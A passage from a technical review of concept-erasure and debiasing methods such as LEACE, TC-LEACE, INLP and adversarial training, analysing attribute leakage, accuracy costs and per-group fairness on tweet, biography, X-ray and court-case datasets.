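An attacker that uses only the diagnosis scores 0.5 on this measure. He and colleagues compared LEACE with a class-by-class version, TC-LEACE, on encodings from a model trained on chest X-rays:

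| AUROC | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed two common checks. A linear attacker scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, and the attack on all patients scored 0.804, no better than predicting from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still predict who had a tube, scoring 0.771.

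Part of this leakage is a necessary result of erasing the attribute over the whole population. Let $q$ be the share of people in class 1, $\rho_y$ the share of class $y$ that has the attribute, $\mu_y$ the average encoding in class $y$, and $c_y$ the covariance between encoding and attribute within that class. Then

$$\text{Cov}(H, Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

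LEACE makes the left side zero. If the attribute is more common in one class and the classes still have different average encodings, the last term is not zero. At least one of $c_0$ and $c_1$ must then be nonzero to cancel it, so a linear attacker can find the attribute within that class. The same holds for SPLINCE, which deliberately preserves the difference between the classes.

This happens, for example, with the tweets at a skew of 0.8, where LEACE turned the encoding $(z, y)$ into $(0,\ y - 0.6z)$. Among happy tweets, the second number is 0.4 for AAE and 1.6 for SAE, so a linear attacker applied only to happy tweets can identify their dialect every time.

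TC-LEACE instead requires the covariance to be zero within each class:

$$\text{Cov}\big(r(H),\ Z \mid Y = y\big) = 0 \quad \text{for every class } y$$

and makes the smallest change that achieves this. It has the same aim as the class-by-class variant of INLP, but takes a single calculation and deletes at most two directions for a yes-or-no target and two groups. Fitting it requires both labels for each example, while applying it requires neither. On the tweets it gives $(0.6y,\ y)$, which contains the sentiment and nothing else. An attacker can still guess the dialect from the sentiment 80% of the time, but learns nothing more from the encoding.

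On the X-rays, TC-LEACE mainly helped the target task, reducing the linear classifier's loss of AUROC from 0.176 to 0.042 with about the same within-class leakage as LEACE. Its leakage score across all patients was higher because it keeps the association between tubes and diagnosis, so LEACE would have looked better in an audit that used only that score. Neither method prevented nonlinear attackers from recovering the attribute.

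The linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, mostly because of a shortage of data, as only 170 of the 19,237 images show a tube without a pneumothorax. When He and colleagues fitted each eraser on the encodings to be released, the linear attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two classes after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

The face experiments suggest that the class-by-class constraint matters mainly when the target and attribute are strongly associated. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the within-class leakage, measured as the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5. TC-LEACE did less harm to linear classifiers in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, but its advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The algebra applies equally to text, but the amounts of leakage may differ.

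### A general signal or a quirk of one dataset

An attacker can succeed by using a general sign of gender or age, or a pattern that exists only in one collection of texts. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, tested which was the case for the encoders trained to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. They give the phrase "as a mother" as an example of a general sign of gender. The word "bling", by contrast, may suggest one age range in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. Other correlations arise by chance in a finite sample.

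They trained attackers on the original tweets and tested them on other collections, all balanced so that chance was 50%:

| Test texts | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Crowdflower tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
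| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Most of the leakage disappeared outside the original collection, even for encoders trained without an adversary. The clearest exception was age in blogs, where the attacker did better on the adversarially trained encoder. Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 people the ten tweets for which the attackers had predicted the author's gender most confidently. The participants' ratings did not differ significantly between tweets by men and tweets by women.

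Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original leakage came from spurious correlations and would not bias decisions on new samples. The first claim is plausible, especially since the collection has only 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. A test set of 10,000 tweets could come from a few dozen people or fewer, so the number of authors is a better guide to its reliability than the number of tweets.

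The second part is less certain. Blog encodings may also reveal gender, but an attacker trained on tweets could miss it because the encoder represents the two kinds of text differently. A new attacker trained on labelled blogs might recover gender from them. The experiment also covers only age and gender, so it doesn't show that the leakage of race from the dialect tweets was spurious.

A leakage score is specific to the encoder, attacker and collection of texts used to measure it. Applying the same attacker to new authors and other collections can show whether the signal is general. Testing whether a recipient with labelled data could recover the attribute requires training new attackers on the kind of text that the recipient will have.

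## What removal costs on the target task

In the first experiments on INLP, removing dialect from tweets lowered sentiment accuracy by 1 percentage point when dialect and sentiment were unrelated, and by 17 points when they were strongly associated. Some later studies found that removal made classifiers more accurate. The results differ largely because the studies used different test data, but removal can also discard information that helps predict the target.

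### INLP on tweets and biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues applied the class-by-class variant of INLP to their DeepMoji classifier, using 50,000 tweets of each sentiment and 50,000 in each dialect.

| Skew | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 19 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 29 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 66% | 38 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 45 | 15 |

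The trade-off was worst at a skew of 0.7, where the classifier lost 15 points of accuracy and the gap narrowed by 14. This may be due more to the number of rounds than to the skew. Ravfogel and colleagues call the number of rounds they chose somewhat arbitrary, and the table shows only one stopping point for each skew.

For the biographies, they used the original split of 65% training, 10% development and 25% test data. They froze the encoders and trained a linear classifier to predict the 28 professions.

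| Encoding | INLP rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RMS gap before | RMS gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| FastText word vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 18.4 | 9.5 |

The paper doesn't explain why accuracy rose for the word-count encoding. It has one number for every word in the vocabulary, so 100 deletions remove only a tiny share of the encoding, and they may have reduced overfitting.

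With word counts, one can also see which words the projection affected. The projection changed the weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" the most, as one would hope. But "specializes" and "practices", which look more like evidence of a profession than of a gender, were also near the top of the list. On average, the weights of gender-associated words changed only 1.23 times as much as those of the whole vocabulary.

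### Test data with and without the skew

Whether removal appears to help or harm depends partly on how often the test data reward the shortcut. Let $M$ be the accuracy on tweets that fit the training association (happy AAE and sad SAE tweets), and $m$ the accuracy on tweets that go against it. If a share $s$ of the test tweets fit the association, then

$$\text{accuracy} = sM + (1 - s)\,m$$

Removing a classifier's ability to use the protected attribute as a shortcut usually lowers accuracy on the majority group and raises it on the minority group. In overall accuracy, the majority group's accuracy counts four times as much as the minority group's when 80% of test examples come from the majority group, and the two count equally when the test data is balanced.

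Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, trained classifiers on tweets with a skew of 0.8 and tested them on both kinds of data. On the skewed test with DeepMoji encodings, adversarial training lowered $M$ from 90.3% to 79.7% and raised $m$ from 53.2% to 70.4%, so overall accuracy fell from 82.9% to 77.8%. For the same two classifiers on balanced tweets, the formula gives an accuracy of about 71.7% without adversarial training and 75.0% with it. The adversarially trained classifier is more accurate when the test skew is below 0.62.

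Ravfogel and colleagues don't state the skew of their test tweets. However, their original classifier became more accurate as the skew grew, which is what one would expect if the shortcut also worked on the test data. Its 84% at a skew of 0.8 is also close to the 82.9% that Kuzmin and colleagues measured on skewed tweets and far from the 71.4% they measured on balanced ones. Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment accuracy rose with the skew too, so their test tweets were probably skewed as well. Han and colleagues used balanced test tweets in their study of diverse adversaries. All the classifiers in this table learned from tweets with a skew of 0.8:

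| Study | Method | Test tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Goldberg | One adversary | Probably skewed | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Kuzmin and colleagues | One adversary | Skewed | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| Kuzmin and colleagues | One adversary | Balanced | 71.4% | 73.4% |
| Han and colleagues | One adversary | Balanced | 71.6% | 74.3% |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | INLP | Probably skewed | 84% | 67% |
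| Kuzmin and colleagues | INLP | Skewed | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Kuzmin and colleagues | INLP | Balanced | 71.4% | 68.4% |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on skewed tests and raised it on balanced ones, as the formula predicts. INLP did not improve accuracy on either. In Kuzmin and colleagues' skewed test, INLP kept its accuracy because it had almost no effect, reducing the RMS gap only from 38.5 to 37.8 points. In their balanced test, it reduced the gap from 38.6 to 13.4 points but lost 3 points of accuracy, with large differences between runs.

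Ravfogel and colleagues' own figures also suggest that INLP lost more than the shortcut. If the TPR gap is the average difference between $M$ and $m$, accuracy on balanced tweets is

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \text{skewed accuracy} - (s - 0.5) \times \text{gap}$$

At a skew of 0.8, accuracy on a balanced test would be 84 − 0.3 × 45 = 70.5% before INLP and 67 − 0.3 × 15 = 62.5% after it. The loss would therefore be about 8 points, compared with 17 on the skewed test.

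INLP's drop to 67% accuracy must have come mostly from damage to the evidence about sentiment, not from the difference in base rates. Full marginal independence would limit accuracy to 70% at this skew, close to the observed 67%, but INLP did not reach independence. An accuracy of 67% with a gap of 15 points means an $M$ of about 70% and an $m$ of about 55%. Such a classifier labels about 65% of AAE tweets and 35% of SAE tweets happy. With prediction rates 30 points apart, the ceiling is 85%, 18 points above the classifier's accuracy.

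On biographies, the gender balance of the test set made little difference to how removal affected accuracy. Kuzmin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on nine common professions and tested it on the original mix of men and women and on a version with equal numbers of each in every profession. Adversarial training changed accuracy from 89.7% to 89.4% on the original mix and from 89.1% to 89.3% on the balanced one. INLP lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on each, far less than in the original experiment, but it narrowed the RMS gap by no more than half a point.

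### Attribute classifiers that use evidence about the target

The proof by Kumar and colleagues that an attribute classifier can rely on features of the target task offers an explanation for the lost evidence. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The encoder is frozen, and separate numbers in the encoding carry the evidence about the target and the evidence about the attribute.
- A linear classifier that uses only the attribute's own numbers can classify everyone correctly.
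- Among the texts closest to that classifier's boundary, the target's numbers also separate the groups.
- Training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest text.

The first two assumptions favour removal, since they make a clean attribute classifier possible. The third is where the association between attribute and target comes in. Suppose the first number in each encoding is evidence about profession (positive for nurses) and the second is evidence about gender (positive for women):

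| | Encoding | Distance to boundary, gender evidence only | Distance to boundary, equal weights | Encoding after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 | (2, −2) |

Both classifiers predict everyone's gender correctly, but training selects the one with equal weights because its margin is wider, 1.41 instead of 1. Deleting that classifier's direction gives the female nurse and the male surgeon the same encoding, so it no longer distinguishes their professions, even though the first number had identified everyone's profession perfectly. A second round of deletion would remove what is left of the encoding.

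For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues study a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder. They prove that there is a layer that still uses the attribute but gives the target classifier a wider margin than a layer that doesn't, without making the adversary more accurate. Under further assumptions about the texts nearest the decision boundaries, this layer also scores better on the combined objective. In that case, the optimum of the training objective can be an encoder for which the adversary's accuracy doesn't reveal the attribute, even though the target classifier still uses it.

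They tested the theory on classifiers that had never been able to use the attribute, which a good removal method should leave unchanged. For sentiment, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on SAE tweets only, so it could not learn to rely on dialect. They then ran INLP on data in which the attribute and the target were associated to varying degrees. The other tasks were to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, with gender as the attribute, and whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of words such as "no" and "never" as the attribute.

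At every skew above 0.5, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance on the contradiction task and to below 60% on both tweet tasks. Accuracy on the contradiction task did not collapse when the two labels were unrelated. The main experiments froze the final layer, which is harsher than INLP's standard procedure, but accuracy fell similarly when Kumar and colleagues retrained that layer after every round. The encodings shrank but, contrary to the theory, did not go to zero, probably because they contained other features unrelated to the attribute.

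To judge a finished classifier $f$, they propose a spuriousness score. It compares the classifier's accuracy on texts that go against the association, $Acc^{f}_{min}$, with the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same texts, $Acc^{*}_{min}$:

$$\left|\,1 - \frac{Acc^{f}_{min}}{Acc^{*}_{min}}\,\right|$$

A classifier with 60% accuracy where a clean one reaches 75% has a score of 0.2. By this measure, adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words, and it did not significantly reduce reliance on race or gender in the tweets. Starting adversarial training from a clean contradiction classifier made the score worse. A bad score can result from reliance on the attribute or from other damage, because a classifier that has lost information about the target will also do badly on these texts.

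### Methods that protect the target label

The class-by-class variant of INLP avoids the failure in the example, because a gender classifier trained only on nurses has to use the second number. Kumar and colleagues also train on a single target class when they need a clean attribute classifier for comparison. Their INLP experiments mixed data from several target classes, so those results are weaker evidence against the class-by-class variant.

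That variant still lost 17 points on the tweets. Texts in the same class can differ in how strongly they express the target, like the mild and furious "negative" texts in the earlier example, and an attribute classifier can pick up these differences. Each round with an inefficient classifier also adds to the risk of deleting something useful.

LEACE doesn't train an attribute classifier, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it can damage performance on the target task for a related reason. It makes the average encoding the same in both groups, so every linear sentiment score must also have the same average in both. If 80% of AAE tweets and 20% of SAE tweets are happy, the averages can match only if tweets with the same sentiment get different scores. The simplest way for this to happen is for AAE tweets to get lower scores than SAE tweets with the same sentiment.

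He and colleagues derive the cost of this shift. They assume that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each combination of group and class, and that happy and sad tweets are equally far apart in both groups. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the groups' base rates, $A$ the AUROC within each group, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. For happy AAE tweets against sad SAE tweets, the AUROC becomes

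$$\Phi\big((1 - \beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

and for happy SAE tweets against sad AAE tweets it becomes $\Phi\big((1 + \beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$. With $\beta = 0.6$ and $A = 0.84$, these are 0.65 and 0.94. On test tweets with the same skew, 64% of all comparisons between a happy and a sad tweet are of the first kind and only 4% of the second, so overall AUROC is 0.73. On balanced tweets each kind makes up a quarter, and overall AUROC is 0.82. The same eraser therefore costs 11 points of AUROC on one test and 2 on the other, relative to a score without the shift. In He and colleagues' experiments on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the predicted costs tracked the measured ones.

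TC-LEACE avoids the shift, which probably explains why it reduced target-task performance so much less than LEACE on the chest X-rays. Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE by predicting whether a biography belonged to a professor. They strengthened the association between gender and profession in the training data and tested on biographies without that association. The stronger the association in training, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL in both overall and worst-group accuracy. They refitted the final layer with regularisation because the three methods would have been equivalent without it.

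SPLINCE had a clearer advantage when the final layer stayed fixed. Holstege and colleagues tried to stop language models from associating occupations with men because of stereotypes ("plumber"), while keeping associations that are part of a word's meaning ("waiter"). In Llama 2 7B, before any removal, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The multiplier fell to 12.1 after LEACE and rose to 24.3 after SPLINCE, and every method removed most of the effect of stereotypes. Because SPLINCE strengthened the factual association, preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve a model's behaviour exactly. In Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE weakened the association, from 19.0 to 13.4, but LEACE weakened it more, to 7.7.

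### Abstaining when unsure

Some systems pass their lowest-confidence predictions to a person. For these systems, overall accuracy matters less than how many of the classifier's errors are among those predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors on 100 texts, and 8 of them are among its 20 lowest-confidence predictions. If a person handles those 20, the error rate on the other 80 is 2 in 80, or 2.5%. A second classifier makes 11 errors, with only 4 among its 20 lowest-confidence predictions, so its error rate on the other 80 is 7 in 80, or 8.8%. The second classifier is much less safe to use in this way, although its overall accuracy is only one point lower.

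Kuzmin and colleagues measured this with the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate on the answered texts against the share of texts answered. A smaller area under the curve is better. These are the relative changes after removal, using a hybrid uncertainty score that usually worked well, with DeepMoji for the tweets and BERT for the biographies:

| | Adversary: errors | Adversary: area | INLP: errors | INLP: area |
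|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, skewed test | +30% | +69% | +4% | +4% |
| Tweets, balanced test | −7% | −9% | +10% | +26% |
| Biographies, original test | +3% | +11% | +2% | +5% |
| Biographies, balanced test | −2% | +4% | +2% | +10% |

Researchers have concluded that debiasing can hurt selective classification more than plain accuracy, especially on skewed test sets. Part of this effect comes from how the area under the risk-coverage curve is calculated. For a classifier that always ranks its errors as least certain, the area is roughly proportional to the square of the error rate, so 30% more errors would increase it by about 69% even if the ranking were no worse. Several of the differences on biographies are also smaller than the variation between runs.

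Better evidence that removal can worsen the ranking comes from the simplest uncertainty score, the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen answer. On the original mix of biographies, INLP increased the number of errors by 2% but the area under this score's curve by 37%. With the hybrid score, which also depends on how far an encoding is from the training data, the area increased by only 5%. Anyone who uses a confidence threshold should therefore reset it after removal and consider a different uncertainty score.

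The effect on fairness can also change once a person takes over some of the decisions. One method in the study, which penalises differences in loss between groups, was about as fair as the others on biographies when the classifier classified every text. Once a person handled more than 15% of the texts, this method was less fair than using the classifier with no debiasing.

### Choosing a stopping point

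INLP produces a series of classifiers, one after each round, and adversarial training produces one for each value of $\lambda$. Plotting accuracy against the TPR gap for all of them shows what each further reduction in the gap costs, such as the small cost of INLP's first 180 rounds on the skewed tweets. A practical procedure is:

1. Build a development set with the mix of groups and classes expected in use, and a balanced one as well if that mix may change.
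2. Decide how much accuracy to give up and the lowest acceptable TPR for each group before looking at any results.
3. Every few rounds, refit the final layer and record accuracy, the gap and each group's TPR. For adversarial training, do this for each $\lambda$.
4. Discard any classifier that another one beats on both accuracy and gap.
5. Of those that meet the limits, take the one with the smallest gap, and evaluate it once on the test data.

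Small differences in the gap are rarely worth pursuing. Only about 500 of the 5,000 tweets in Kuzmin and colleagues' skewed development set were sad AAE tweets. A TPR near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points on 500 tweets, so two classifiers whose gaps differ by a point or two are practically tied.

To choose automatically, Kuzmin and colleagues minimise the distance to a perfect classifier, after rescaling both measures. Without the rescaling, and with the gap written as a fraction, the distance is

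$$\sqrt{(1 - \text{accuracy})^2 + \text{gap}^2}$$

On Ravfogel and colleagues' tweets, INLP reduces this distance from 0.48 to 0.36 at a skew of 0.8. At a skew of 0.7 the distance stays at 0.42, so by this measure losing 15 points of accuracy brought no net improvement. The formula weights a point of accuracy and a point of the gap equally, which may not suit the application. It can also rate useless classifiers too favourably. One that gives every tweet the same answer has a distance of 0.50, barely worse than the original classifier's 0.48 at a skew of 0.8.

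Stopping as soon as target accuracy starts to drop is also risky. In Kumar and colleagues' synthetic task, a classifier had to detect number words in sentences whose length was associated with the answer. The classifier ignored length at first, but at a skew of 0.8, by the round in which accuracy dropped, changing only a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. This happened because the first projections had mixed evidence of length with evidence of number words. Before accepting an early stopping point, it is safer to check that accuracy on texts that go against the association is no lower than it was before removal.

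## Whether disadvantaged groups are classified more accurately

In tweet datasets that researchers built so that dialect correlates with sentiment, removing the attribute has clearly improved accuracy on tweets that go against the correlation. On biographies and court cases, where the correlations arose naturally, accuracy for the worst-served groups has improved less and often fallen. Many studies report the difference between groups without each group's accuracy, so they can't help settle whether disadvantaged groups are classified more accurately.

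### Gaps without levels

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, complain that most papers on debiasing report a measure of bias and performance on the whole dataset or the minority group, but leave out the majority group's performance. Recent work on erasure has similar omissions. Saillenfest and Lemberger judge fairness by the TPR gap, and Simai and colleagues plot overall profession accuracy against how well an attacker recovers gender. Neither measure shows whether the classifier recognises more female surgeons after erasure.

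*Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) proposes a fairness measure that combines the relative performance of the best-off and worst-off groups with the worst-off group's absolute performance. The measure penalises a method that closes a gap by harming everyone. But a single score may not show which of the two parts improved, so it is simpler to publish each group's rates.

Readers can sometimes work out the rates themselves. Suppose group A makes up a share $p$ of a class, the class as a whole has a true positive rate of $T$, and $Gap$ is group A's rate minus group B's. Then

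$$TPR_A = T + (1 - p)\,Gap, \qquad TPR_B = T - p\,Gap$$

Accuracy for each group can't be calculated from an RMS gap over 28 professions, because the RMS combines the professions and drops the signs of their gaps. For the tweets, a balanced test makes it possible to calculate average accuracy for pairs of groups. The two combinations that were common in training (happy AAE and sad SAE tweets) have an average accuracy equal to the overall accuracy plus half the average gap. For the two rare combinations, it is the overall accuracy minus half the average gap.

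The following estimates come from published accuracies and gaps for classifiers trained at a skew of 0.8.

| Study | Method | Common combinations | Rare combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Three diverse adversaries | 92% → 83% | 52% → 66% |
| Kuzmin and colleagues | One adversary | 90% → 80% | 53% → 70% |
| Kuzmin and colleagues | INLP | 91% → 75% | 52% → 62% |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | INLP | 93% → 70% | 48% → 55% |

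Every method made the classifier more accurate on the rare combinations. Adversarial training raised accuracy on them by 14 to 17 points and lowered it on the common combinations by 9 or 10. INLP raised accuracy on the rare combinations by only 7 to 10 points and lowered it on the common ones by 16 to 23.

The rare combinations include tweets in both dialects, so these gains don't show that AAE authors as a group were better off. Han and colleagues published separate gaps for happy and sad tweets, which allow an estimate of accuracy for each dialect. By that estimate, diverse adversaries raised accuracy from about 67% to 70% for AAE and from about 76% to 79% for SAE, leaving AAE eight points behind. Both gains depend on the test set being balanced. On tweets skewed like the training data, the same classifiers would have lost about four points, averaged over the two dialects.

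### Part-of-speech tagging

Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) report the most favourable early result in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*. They trained a recurrent network to label each word's part of speech, alongside two adversaries that predicted the writer's sex and age group. They had only 600 labelled sentences from TrustPilot reviews, so they first trained the network on a larger collection of web text. They also tested it on African-American Vernacular English (AAVE, another name for AAE), which they kept out of training.

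| Test texts | Ordinary training | With adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews by women | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| Reviews by men | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| Reviews by people over 45 | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| Reviews by people under 35 | 89.9% | 92.0% |
| AAVE song lyrics | 73.7% | 80.5% |
| AAVE subtitles | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| AAVE tweets | 59.9% | 65.4% |

The tagger's accuracy rose for every group. Among the reviewers, it rose most for the under-35s, who had started lowest, and this narrowed the gap between the two age groups from 1.5 points to 0.3.

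It is less clear that hiding sex and age caused the improvement. The adversaries never received dialect labels, so they can't have taught the network to hide AAVE directly. Li and colleagues suspect that the adversarial loss acted as a regulariser, keeping the network from overfitting a very small training set. Training an adversary on randomly assigned labels would have tested this, since an equal gain in accuracy would have shown that hiding the protected attributes had not caused the improvement.

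Other details make removal a doubtful explanation. The adversaries' loss had a weight of only 0.001, compared with 0.5 to 5 in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. The adversaries received only the network's final states, whereas the tagger used a separate state for each word, and these per-word states may still have revealed the author's sex or age. Li and colleagues give no leakage figures for the tagging experiment.

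They did measure leakage in a second experiment, which predicted the star rating of a review. With adversaries for sex, age and country together, the rate at which the country could be recovered fell from 53.4% to 28.1%, where chance is 20%. The overall F1 score for ratings barely changed, from 40.1 to 40.2. The leakage figures may be too low because they come from the networks used as adversaries, not from new attackers. The paper doesn't break down the rating scores by group. The only evidence of a gain for each group therefore concerns grammar, where knowing an author's sex and age helps little in predicting the right answer.

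### Biographies

Zhu and colleagues reported the true positive rate for each gender in each profession before and after INLP. They trained a logistic regression on BERT encodings of the biographies and averaged the results of five runs.

| | Before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.89% | 78.14% |
| RMS gap | 15.65 | 12.11 |
| TPR, women | 80.58% | 78.90% |
| TPR, men | 78.70% | 76.77% |

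The RMS gap fell by more than a fifth, but the classifier became worse at recognising the professions of both women and men. The difference between the overall rates for women and men grew slightly, from 1.88 points to 2.13. It can grow while the RMS gap shrinks because the overall rates, unlike the RMS gap, give more weight to larger professions.

Under Zhu and colleagues' do-no-harm test, a method reaches "base satisfaction" if it narrows the gap without harming the worse-served group, and "advanced satisfaction" if it doesn't harm the other group either. The gap must fall substantially under the written definition, but any fall seems to count in the tables. For example, the result for poets counts as a pass, although their gap narrowed only from 1.52 points to 1.38.

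INLP fails at both levels on the overall figures. When the test is applied to a single profession, the group to protect is whichever gender the original classifier recognised less often in that profession, so it is women among surgeons and men among nurses. The results vary widely:

| Profession | Worse-served gender | Its TPR | Other gender's TPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga teacher | Men | 43.4% → 57.2% | 67.6% → 69.9% | 24.2 → 12.7 |
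| Comedian | Women | 62.3% → 70.6% | 78.3% → 80.1% | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Surgeon | Women | 36.1% → 42.6% | 62.4% → 58.3% | 26.2 → 15.6 |
| Interior designer | Men | 44.2% → 54.5% | 68.7% → 61.3% | 24.4 → 6.8 |
| Nurse | Men | 70.4% → 67.7% | 80.5% → 75.5% | 10.1 → 7.9 |
| DJ | Women | 46.3% → 43.5% | 75.5% → 69.7% | 29.3 → 26.2 |
| Physician | Men | 78.5% → 74.6% | 95.2% → 94.8% | 16.8 → 20.2 |

By this count, the worse-served gender gained in 13 of the 28 professions and lost in 15. The other gender also gained in seven of those 13 and lost in all 15 of the others.

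A narrower gap does not reliably show that INLP helped the worse-served gender. The gap narrowed in 24 professions, but the worse-served gender gained in only 12 of them. In the other 12, the gap narrowed because INLP made results worse for the better-served gender.

The average effect also depends on how the professions are weighted. If every profession counts equally, the worse-served gender gained 1.7 points and the other lost 2.4. Both women and men lost when each person counts equally. The professions where both genders lost include professors, who make up about 30% of the dataset, while many of the clearest gains are in small professions. When Zhu and colleagues weighted their test by the number of people affected, INLP did much worse than it did without the weighting.

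Many of the individual changes are uncertain. After INLP, the standard deviation between runs is often several percentage points, and more than 14 for female DJs. For the worse-served gender, seven of the 13 gains are more than twice their standard error over the five runs, but none of the 15 losses is, so the gains in particular professions are better established than the losses. These figures don't include the uncertainty from chance in the test data. For example, the published rates for male paralegals are consistent with a test set of 62 men, of whom the classifier recognised 4 before INLP and an average of about 11 afterwards.

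A stable gap between groups can be misleading, as the results for surgeons show. After INLP, the rates at which male and female surgeons were recognised each had a standard deviation of more than 9 points between runs, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points because the two rates rose and fell together. Reporting only the gap would make the method look highly reproducible, even though one run might recognise far fewer female surgeons than the next.

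Zhu and colleagues also tried INLP after adding copies of the biographies with the gendered words swapped. Accuracy for the gender that had been classified less accurately then rose in 15 professions instead of 13, which they did not consider a large improvement.

### A recent comparison of erasers

Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, compared several erasers by worst-group F1, defined here as the lower of the two groups' class-averaged F1 scores. For the biographies, they published a main set of results and a later set averaged over three runs. KCE is a nonlinear method related to R-LACE, and SUP is another projection method.

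| Method | Biographies, main results | Biographies, three runs | Tweets, main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no removal | 70.7 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| INLP | 70.3 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| R-LACE | 69.1 | 67.7 | 61.0 |
| LEACE | 70.5 | 67.1 | 61.1 |
| KCE | 68.6 | 66.6 | 61.4 |
| SUP | 71.0 | 65.8 | 61.8 |
| KINDER | 73.9 | 71.7 | 65.3 |

On biographies, four of the five older erasers lowered worst-group F1 in the main results but raised it in the three-run results, and the fifth, SUP, did the opposite. The score for BERT without removal also differed by 4.3 points between the two sets of results, more than any of these erasers changed it in either set. Settings in the later evaluation were chosen by average performance over three runs, which may explain part of the difference.

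The three-run results are still the better evidence, and they are mildly favourable. LEACE reduced the RMS gap from 19.6 points to 13.0 and raised worst-group F1 by 0.6, while overall F1 fell by 0.9, so the decline was probably in the better-served gender. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that both genders did worse overall, because an F1 score averaged over classes weights small and large professions equally.

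Mogharabin and colleagues tuned the older erasers for performance on the target task, which favours settings that remove little. On tweets, the RMS gap was 17.5 without removal, 17.9 after INLP and 18.6 after LEACE. Neither eraser made the classifier fairer by that measure, so these results can't show how a stronger setting would affect the worst-served group.

KINDER itself raised worst-group F1 by 3 to 5 points. It feeds each encoding $z$ through a set of random functions of the form

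$$\cos(\omega \cdot z + b)$$

and then deletes the directions in which the groups' average results differ. The cosines allow a linear final layer to draw curved boundaries between classes, which may itself improve the classifier. Overall F1 also rose by about 3 points on tweets and biographies in the main results. A classifier with the cosines but without the deletion would show how much of the gain came from removing the attribute.

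The gain also does not seem to require complete removal of the protected attribute. In a separate test on tweets, the mildest version of KINDER reduced a measure of dependence on dialect by only 2.5%, and the strongest reduced it by 57%.

### Court cases

In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial removal on four collections of court cases. The tasks were to predict which human rights a European state had violated, the subject of a US Supreme Court case, whether a Swiss court would approve a request, and the severity of a crime in China. They trained models on older cases and tested them on newer ones, as would happen in real use.

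The scores below are worst-group F1. With balanced sampling, each training batch contained equal numbers of examples from every group. The adversarial method also used balanced sampling, so the middle column is the better baseline.

| Collection and attribute | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, defendant state | 44.9 | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| Europe, applicant's gender | 54.4 | 54.5 | 51.5 |
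| Europe, applicant's age | 46.2 | 48.7 | 40.6 |
| US, type of respondent | 70.8 | 70.9 | 53.1 |
| US, direction of decision | 76.6 | 76.0 | 40.3 |
| Switzerland, language | 65.0 | 61.7 | 59.0 |
| Switzerland, legal area | 56.9 | 55.5 | 50.0 |
| Switzerland, region | 63.9 | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| China, defendant's gender | 60.1 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
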